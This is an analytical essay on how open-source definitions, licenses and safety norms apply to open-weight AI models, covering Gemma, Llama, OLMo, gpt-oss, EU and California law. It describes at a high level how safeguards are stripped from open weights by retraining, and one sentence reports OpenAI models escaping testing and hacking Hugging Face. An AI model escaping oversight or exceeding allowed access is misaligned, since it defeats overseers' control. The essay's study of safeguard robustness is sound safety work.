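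The European Commission (2025) explained in its July guidelines which models qualify for the open-source exemption. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a model, as does requiring companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate license. Proportionate safety terms may be acceptable. The developer does not have to publish the training data. But an open license reveals little about that data, so even an exempt company must publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

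The Commission's test is the most lenient on data because it only decides who gets an exemption from some paperwork, and public weights and instructions supply much of the same information. The strongest models don't benefit, since the exemption excludes models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety, whatever the license.

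### Four models under four tests

Google's Gemma 4 has public weights under Apache 2.0, but Google has not published the training data. Meta's Llama 4 has public weights under a license that forbids certain uses and requires large companies to ask permission. OLMo, from the non-profit Ai2, comes with its data, code and weights. The fourth example is a hypothetical medical language model that a hospital trained on patients' records and published with its code and a full description of the data.

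| Model | Open Source Initiative | Debian's Proposal A | Free Software Foundation | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Not open source | Not free | Nonfree | Qualifies if it poses no systemic risk |
| Llama 4 | Not open source | Already non-free because of its license | Nonfree | Does not qualify |
| OLMo | Open source | Free if the licenses on its data allow | Free only if all its data are | Qualifies |
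| Medical model | Open source | Not free | Nonfree, but use may be excusable | Qualifies |

The OSI and its critics agree about Gemma 4 and Llama 4, which resemble the models most people download. They disagree about the medical model and, to some extent, about OLMo. The analysis group Open Future argued in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) that the definition is valuable mainly because it makes clear what is not open source.

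Llama fails every test, for several reasons. Its license limits use, and Meta has not disclosed its training data, as Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* pointed out when the OSI published its definition. The Commission would object to the requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask Meta for a license. BigCode thoroughly documented the data for StarCoder2, its successor to StarCoder, but the model's license forbids certain uses. The OSI's volunteers concluded that StarCoder2 would probably pass if BigCode changed those terms.

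OLMo's training data are public, but its developers don't have the right to license much of the text, which comes from web pages whose authors never put them under a free license. The FSF would therefore probably reject the model. Published data can also disappear. Pythia, another model that passed the OSI's trial, was trained on a collection that included nearly 200,000 books. The site hosting those books took them down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, so anyone who wants to repeat the training now has to find a surviving copy.

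### Which developers changed their licenses

In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* still listed Llama, Gemma and many of DeepSeek's models as having use restrictions. By then, several of the largest developers of open-weight models were moving to standard open-source licenses.

| Developer | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Custom license with use restrictions for V3 (December 2024) | MIT, starting with R1 (January 2025) |
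| Alibaba (Qwen) | Apache 2.0 for most Qwen2.5 models; a custom license with a 100-million-user threshold for the largest (September 2024) | Apache 2.0 for all the open-weight models in the first Qwen3 release (April 2025) |
| Google (Gemma) | Custom terms with a list of prohibited uses, up to Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 (April 2026) |
| Meta (Llama) | Custom license with a 700-million-user threshold since Llama 2 (July 2023) | The same threshold in Llama 4 (April 2025) |

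The new terms apply only to new models, so anyone running Gemma 3 is still bound by its list of prohibited uses. Not every company made this move. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT license, which requires products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

People who adapt models have moved in the same direction. In 2025, Benjamin Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that adapted versions tended to carry more permissive or copyleft licenses than the originals, often in breach of the original terms. The people adapting them may prefer open-source licenses, or they may simply not have read the original license.

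Developers became less open about data over the same period. Shayne Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face up to August 2025 and found that models with open weights alone had overtaken fully open-source ones for the first time.

### Community pressure and commercial motives

The companies have given some reasons for changing their licenses. When DeepSeek released R1, it said its custom license had made the terms harder for developers to understand. In its *Gemma 4* announcement, Google attributed the change to listening closely to "what innovators need". Those innovators probably included both critics of the old terms and businesses whose lawyers had to review them.

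Google had a commercial interest in the license. Seroter (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, presented it to cloud customers as "commercially permissive" on the day of the release. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) post on its open-source blog described open technology as good for the company as well as for its users. By April 2026, a business that wanted to avoid custom terms could choose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or OpenAI, which had released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. Google adopted the same license after these competitors, so it was probably responding to them.

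Developers also used Gemma widely under its old license, downloading its models over 400 million times and publishing more than 100,000 variants. The license may have driven many developers away, but enough remained that Google could have kept it.

The dispute over definitions was probably not the main reason DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google adopted standard licenses. The best evidence is that critics of open-weight models had asked for both standard licenses and published training data, and the companies changed only the license. A standard license has little downside for a developer, and customers like it, while publishing the data would help rivals and give copyright owners evidence for lawsuits. If the dispute had been the main cause, at least one of the companies would probably have published its training data or a full description of the data. None has done so for these models.

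One supporter of Debian's 2025 proposal hoped for more influence, recalling that when the makers of Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, changed its license in 2000, observers gave Debian part of the credit. But Qt's makers wanted Linux distributions to include programs that depended on it, whereas AI companies reach their users through Hugging Face and their own services. Even Zhou accepted in the appendix that leaving models out of Debian would not be a problem for users.

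The community's influence was probably less direct. MIT and Apache 2.0 were useful to AI companies because decades of open-source practice had made businesses comfortable with them. Developers had also insisted that "open source" means no restrictions on use, so a company that wanted to use the label without dispute had an obvious choice of license. The Commission excludes user thresholds partly because it borrowed the concept of an open-source license from software. Its guidelines may have given companies another reason to drop such thresholds, but Alibaba had done so three months before the guidelines appeared.

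### Output "at most as free as the model"

During Debian's 2025 debate, Thorsten Glaser proposed in *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) that anything a model generates could "at most be as free as the model itself". Under this rule, if a contributor used a model that belongs in non-free to write a patch, the patched program could not enter main.

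Glaser argued that a model is a derivative work of its training data. He compared training to lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a smaller file, and noted that researchers had recovered recognisable training text from ChatGPT. A model's output would then inherit the conditions on everything the model was trained on. He therefore required that any model in main have free licenses on all its training works, and that others be able to repeat the training with Debian's own tools and get an effectively identical model.

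The compression comparison fits passages that a model has memorised, but LiCoEval's results suggest that these are a small share of model output. Free-software developers have also long used proprietary tools without their programs becoming proprietary, and the SFC cites this precedent in its recommendations. Glaser could reply that an ordinary text editor doesn't insert other people's code.

When he resubmitted the text in February 2026, a developer named Ansgar objected that it would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, LLVM and everything that depends on them, probably even from Debian's non-free section. Those projects already accepted AI-assisted code. Roughly 1,850 patches in the test releases of Linux 7.3 later carried an AI tag, and under the text Debian would have had to remove or replace them all. Using a more open model would have helped little, because even OLMo's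 training text is not all under free licenses.

An operating system cannot drop its own kernel, so the objection was decisive in practice even for people who accepted Glaser's premise. None of the eight texts on the August ballot contained his rule. Glaser seconded the strictest of them, Proposal A, although it did not restrict outside projects such as the kernel.

### Locally run models and the projects that run them

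The August ballot did treat models differently according to where they run. Proposal D would have barred cloud-based AI for sensitive or unpublished data, and Proposal B would have barred tools that send such data to untrusted providers. The winning text has a similar rule. A Debian developer who wants help with an unpublished security report can therefore use a model on her own computer.

For that purpose, she needs the weights and a license that lets her run them. Gemma 4 works as well for her as OLMo, although Google has not released its training data. Running a model locally also protects her from price rises and loss of access, the risks of dependence that worried Rust's developers. Open weights meet these needs without satisfying Allbery or the FSF, which helps explain why there has been more demand for open licenses than for open data.

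The maintainers of software that runs such models have strict rules on AI-generated contributions. The maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, stated in 2026 that they do not accept pull requests written wholly or mostly by AI, and that contributors may use AI only as an assistant. The maintainers of vLLM, which serves models to many users at once, and of Hugging Face's Transformers library accept AI-assisted code but refuse pull requests from a coding agent alone. They expect the person who submits a change to have reviewed every line and to be able to defend it.

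These rules apply whether or not the contributor used an open model. The maintainers build tools for open-weight models and want people to use them, but they have the same limited time for review as everyone else. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, Transformers' maintainers flagged more pull requests as slop than any other project's maintainers did.

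## How open-source principles bear on safety norms for open-weight models

A maintainer who merges a bad patch can remove it in the next release, and most users will update because they want a program that works. A company that discovers a danger in an open-weight model cannot fix it the same way, because everyone who downloaded the weights keeps a working copy and people who want to misuse the model have no reason to replace it. Safety researchers therefore want developers to take precautions before or during a release, and some of these conflict with open-source principles.

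| Norm | What the developer does | Conflict with open-source principles |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measures before release how much the model could help with, for example, a biological attack or a computer break-in | None, although a bad result may stop the release |
| Model report | Publishes how it trained and tested the model, and the risks it knows of | None |
| Use restrictions | Forbids certain purposes, in the license or in a separate policy | Direct |
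| Gated download | Makes people accept terms or apply before they can download | Partial |
| Filtered training data | Removes dangerous material before training | None in the license |
| Tamper resistance | Trains the model so that its safeguards survive retraining | No legal conflict, but it makes some changes harder on purpose |

Tamper resistance is in tension with the freedom to modify, which the open-source movement values. Free-software developers wrote the third version of the GPL in 2007 partly because some devices would not run modified software. A model that resists retraining in one narrow area restricts users much less, since they can still adapt it for nearly everything else.

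### The argument against limits on purpose

The Open Source Definition does not allow a license to exclude a field of use, such as genetic research or business. One reason is practical. A company may build its product from hundreds of open-source components, and if each author banned different purposes, nobody could work out what the product was allowed to do. Another reason is that authors should not have power over people who merely use their work. Applied to models, the argument runs:

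1. People may use open-source software for any purpose.
2. Weights resemble code, because people copy them, adapt them and build on them.
3. Developers should therefore publish weights without restrictions on use, and without gates to enforce such restrictions.

The premises establish that a model with use restrictions isn't open source, which few people dispute. Showing that the restrictions are wrong also requires the premise that the good from unrestricted use outweighs the harm the restrictions would prevent. That is easy to accept for the date library, which could hardly hurt anyone. For a model, it depends on what the model can do and whether restrictions work.

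Use restrictions on open-weight models have so far worked poorly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why a use policy next to an Apache or MIT license has little legal force. The license already gives everyone broad permission, so the policy contradicts it. A separate policy also needs the user's agreement, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to. Even a custom license may give a developer little to enforce if weights are not protected by copyright, which is likely because copyright requires a human author. Developers also usually can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

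Developers can require people to accept a use policy before downloading a model, even if its license doesn't restrict use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the team behind Apertus, an open Swiss model, publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 but distributes them through a download page that records each person's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. This requirement is easy to avoid because Apache 2.0 lets anyone who downloads the weights post a copy elsewhere, and others can download that copy without agreeing to the policy.

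Use restrictions in open-weight model licenses can prevent some misuse. A company's lawyers will read the terms, and a ban on covert surveillance, for example, may stop a respectable customer. Criminals are unlikely to care, so the restrictions are weakest against the people who worry safety researchers most. Supporters therefore can't rely on them to prevent catastrophes, and critics have a strong practical case even if their objection in principle is wrong.

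### Where weights differ from code

The premise that weights resemble code is weaker when applied to safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a release of weights cannot be undone, and malicious users can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Copies of many open-weight models with their refusals removed are already publicly available.

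Published code, like published model weights, can't be recalled. Derek Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, counts this permanence among the main benefits of open source, because the original developer cannot "pull the rug out" from people who depend on the program. With an open-weight model, permanence protects both a hospital that has built its records system on the model and someone who wants to use the model to attack the hospital. A date library doesn't pose this problem because it has no dangerous use.

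For safety norms, a model's capabilities matter more than the permanence of its release. A conventional program does what its author wrote, but a general-purpose model can do things its developer never planned or tested, and each generation can do more. The harmlessness of an open release in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that one in 2026 will be safe.

Some proposals address safety before the weights are published instead of restricting how people use them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through its own service, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tying each release to testable safety criteria and delaying it if the model fails them. Once the weights are published, the license need not restrict their use. This fits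 open-source principles much better than a list of forbidden uses, although users have to trust the developer's reasons for waiting.

### Marginal risk, defenders and concentrated power

Supporters of open weights argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger that existing models and technologies already pose. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in 2024. By this reasoning, withholding new weights gives no protection if a library book, a search engine or an older model would help an attacker as much.

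The approach has a weakness when many developers apply it in turn. If each releases a model only when it is at most 3% more capable than the best open model available, 24 releases can make the best open model about twice as capable without anyone breaking the rule. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, also wants the risk from Chinese models judged by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. It is concerned that the Chinese state could use AI systems directly and that other countries could come to depend on Chinese models.

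The result also depends on the baseline. Open models may match closed ones that are a few months old, but the closed ones often refuse dangerous requests. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology that could be misused. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the hacking benchmark. An attacker can't easily use a model that refuses instead, so a closed model of equal ability is a poor baseline unless its safeguards are easy to get around.

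The other two replies appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July signed by more than 250 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the surprise release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, set off the campaign. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. They also warn that a few closed models would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers.

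Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in *Our position on open-weights models* that he had ever advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might quickly make a pandemic virus, but a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

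Open-source maintainers' experience with software security supports both sides of the debate over open-weight models. AI tools have found real flaws in their projects, but faster than volunteers can fix them, and an attacker needs only one. Defenders seem worse off in biology, because a population cannot be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. The argument that open weights help defenders is therefore stronger for hacking than for pathogens, and a single answer for all open-weight models would be a mistake.

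The concern about concentrated power does not depend on who wins that race. Keeping a model closed also doesn't make it safe. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban whatever makes them good.

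All three replies are good arguments against banning open weights, which Anthropic says it doesn't want either. They are much weaker arguments against testing a model before release, because testing doesn't restrict users' freedom and a developer can't know the marginal risk without it.

### Responsible-use licenses

Use restrictions in model licenses spread quickly once image and text generators reached the public. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that the share of models under licenses with such restrictions grew from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. These licenses include Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), a family of templates that list forbidden uses. BigScience, an international research collaboration, used a RAIL for its language model BLOOM, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion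 used another. Meta wrote its own restrictions for Llama.

By May 2025 the share was smaller. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which nearly 650,000 had a license. Of these, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had an open-source license. Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026:

| Terms in January 2026 | Share of the 500 most downloaded models |
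|---|---|
| Permissive license | 61.4% |
| Custom license that includes a use policy | 17.8% |
| Gemma models, with a separate use policy | 3.4% |

The model cards of the last two groups, 21.2% in all, mention a use policy. That is higher than 12.1%, but it does not show that restrictions recovered, because a few companies account for many of the most downloaded models. Google has since dropped its custom terms for Gemma 4. Chae and colleagues also left out Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. They did so because neither the model cards nor the licenses mention the policy, which means a user could download Qwen without learning that it exists.

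Companies favor restrictive model licenses more than individuals do, though both mostly choose Apache 2.0 or MIT. Wang et al. (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found that licenses written specially for AI were more common among company models. Some individual programmers also want restrictions, even on software. McDuff and colleagues offered a website that generates licenses with restrictions, and nearly half of the 308 licenses people made with it covered source code.

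Those researchers favour the licenses but concede that tools for detecting violations are severely lacking. No lawsuit appears to have enforced a use restriction on an open-weight model, so the effect of such restrictions on behaviour is unknown.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually tested whether the version they were releasing refused dangerous requests. Such tests are little guide to the risks of open-weight models, because other people can retrain them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and compared the result with other models.

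Retraining considerably improved the model's performance in biology. The altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, then among the strongest open models.

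Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking performance. Even before retraining, the model did not refuse any requests in these tests, and it failed because of general weaknesses, such as giving up on a good approach too soon. Every version scored below o3. No model completed any of the exercises in simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers reached the same conclusion about the retrained gpt-oss. They also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

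Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so their comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. In other respects they may have underestimated the danger, because their training material was limited and attackers may have better tools. They also warned that a series of small steps, each adding little marginal risk, could carry open models past the threshold.

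The method remains more useful than the results. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Reassuring test results for a model from August 2025 are therefore weak evidence about models from late 2026.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

OpenAI had also roughly halved several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as expected of a comparable model trained without the reduction. A model can still learn a fact that appears in the remaining text.

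O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to remove the material from the training data altogether. The team came from the AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two words from a list of terms related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. For the last stage of training, they also tried a more selective filter, in which a small classifier read the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

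The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on a test of hazardous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

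The result has clear limits:

- The models were small and weak for their size, and the test used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.
- A filtered model could still answer when the necessary information was in front of it, for example in a search result.
- No defence withstood retraining combined with such information.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text.

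O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 training steps isn't much for someone who can already retrain a model. They think high-quality dangerous data would be harder to obtain than computing power. They published their models so that other researchers could study them but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had filtered out.

A developer can filter a subject out of a model's training data as a safeguard, publish all the remaining data, and satisfy even those who say open-source AI requires complete training data. But a user with the data and code could add the missing subject and train the model again. Complete openness therefore makes the safeguard easier to undo, though only for someone who can pay for the whole training run, which few attackers could do for a large model.

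A year later, tamper resistance was still unsolved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous skills withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, reports that ready-made safeguards typically fail when people modify the weights, and recommends giving auditors full access to the weights.

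### What open-weight developers published about safety in 2026

Nearly all popular models come with a model card, a page that describes the model. Chae and colleagues found one for 498 of their 500 models, and 376 of the cards had a section on safety. Many of these sections offer only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing a test or its result. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than most developers, and Alibaba's Qwen team wrote less.

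The Apertus team published more than most developers of open-weight models. Besides the weights and code, it released a summary of the model's training content in the European Commission's format, a document on transparency and copyright, and an account of the model's known limitations.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Much of the public evidence about their safety comes from outside testers, some of whom have an interest in the result. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic, a competitor, argued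 in September that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

Chinese institutions test models too. In July 2025, CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and classed nine as "medium risk". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's published results are anonymous, so users usually can't look up a model before downloading it.

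The Chinese developers don't appear to have published retraining tests like OpenAI's for their 2026 models. They may have run such tests privately, but until they publish them, outsiders can't tell whether they considered worst-case misuse before release.

### Open-source groups and AI law

Open-source groups have had their clearest successes with legislators. They usually complain that lawmakers assume a single company makes a product and controls it afterwards.

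California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Developers of open-weight models can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and several large AI companies were among the bill's critics. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controls, and made anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost. The evidence that open-source groups influenced the outcome is therefore stronger for the amendments than for the veto.

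In the EU, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others published joint proposals in 2023 for protecting open-source development in the AI Act. The final law includes an open-source exemption that does not cover the strongest models. The French and German governments also wanted lighter rules, partly to protect their own AI companies, so it is hard to say how much the proposals influenced the law.

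SB 53, the California law that succeeded SB 1047, does not exempt open-weight models or require developers to be able to shut their models down. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so companies are still free to publish their weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much the same.

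Compute thresholds protect small open-source developers more than any exemption does. A non-profit that trains a model with 10²⁴ calculations avoids the main duties everywhere. A company that trained one with 5 × 10²⁵ would fall under the AI Act's rules for systemic risk, which start at 10²⁵, but not under SB 53.

Open-source advocates' best-documented recent success concerned California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which required operating systems to ask for users' ages. Many volunteer Linux distributions have no way to do this. Slater reports that after open-source organisations and developers objected, legislators exempted anyone who distributes software under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it. He argues that duties should match what a developer knows and controls. That principle would excuse a developer from monitoring downloaded copies of a model, but not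 from testing the model before release, while the developer still has full control of it.

### Whether developers' attitudes shaped the norms

The evidence of influence differs from norm to norm.

Open-source principles bear most clearly on use restrictions in model licenses. When Google moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions, it told developers, "You gave us feedback, and we listened," and its open-source team presented the license as bringing free-software values to the model's users. Competition from other open models probably mattered more, but developers had given that feedback. Use restrictions have also influenced the open-source movement. According to McDuff and colleagues, the Open Source Initiative began work on its AI definition partly because so many developers were adopting licenses with such restrictions.

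OpenAI also wrote that it developed gpt-oss "with feedback from the open-source community", without explaining what the feedback changed. It released the models under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy. Rivals had more influence than the community on the decision to release the models, which VentureBeat attributes to competition from open models, starting with DeepSeek's R1. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) also refers in its headline to OpenAI's wish to leave the "wrong side of history", which suggests that the company cared about its reputation too.

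Dangerous-capability tests came from AI companies' own safety policies, and lawmakers have begun to require the tests or reports about them. Open-source advocates have had some influence on how companies interpret the results. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman helped write the 2024 paper on marginal risk, and OpenAI gave extra weight to marginal risk when it assessed gpt-oss. But the reason Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave was that nobody can intervene after an open release, so they might have reached the same method without the paper.

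Hosting platforms have done more than community pressure to make model reports common. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019, and Hugging Face built them into its site. Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between a model's downloads and the amount of its safety documentation, which suggests that users' demands don't drive it. The amount depended mostly on the company. Some newer documents, such as the Apertus team's summary, exist because of EU rules.

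Hugging Face offers access gates, and companies decide whether to use them. There seems to be no documented case of a developer removing or refusing a gate because open-source programmers objected, though some may have done so quietly.

Data filtering has a direct link to open-source AI researchers, since O'Brien and colleagues credit Biderman with the original idea for their experiments. This is evidence about research, not company practice. OpenAI and others also filtered data, for their own reasons. Work on tamper resistance comes mainly from universities and government institutes and has no visible link to open-source communities' attitudes.

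In China, government policy matters at least as much as any community's opinion. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Graham Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

Few of the open-source groups that take part in these debates ban AI-written patches. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation signed the July letter, and all of them build, host or support AI software. The Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation did not sign it. There is no evidence that the bans at Gentoo or Zig affected any company's safety testing, and little reason to expect it, because a developer who refuses all generated code has no particular stake in whether the model that wrote it was open.
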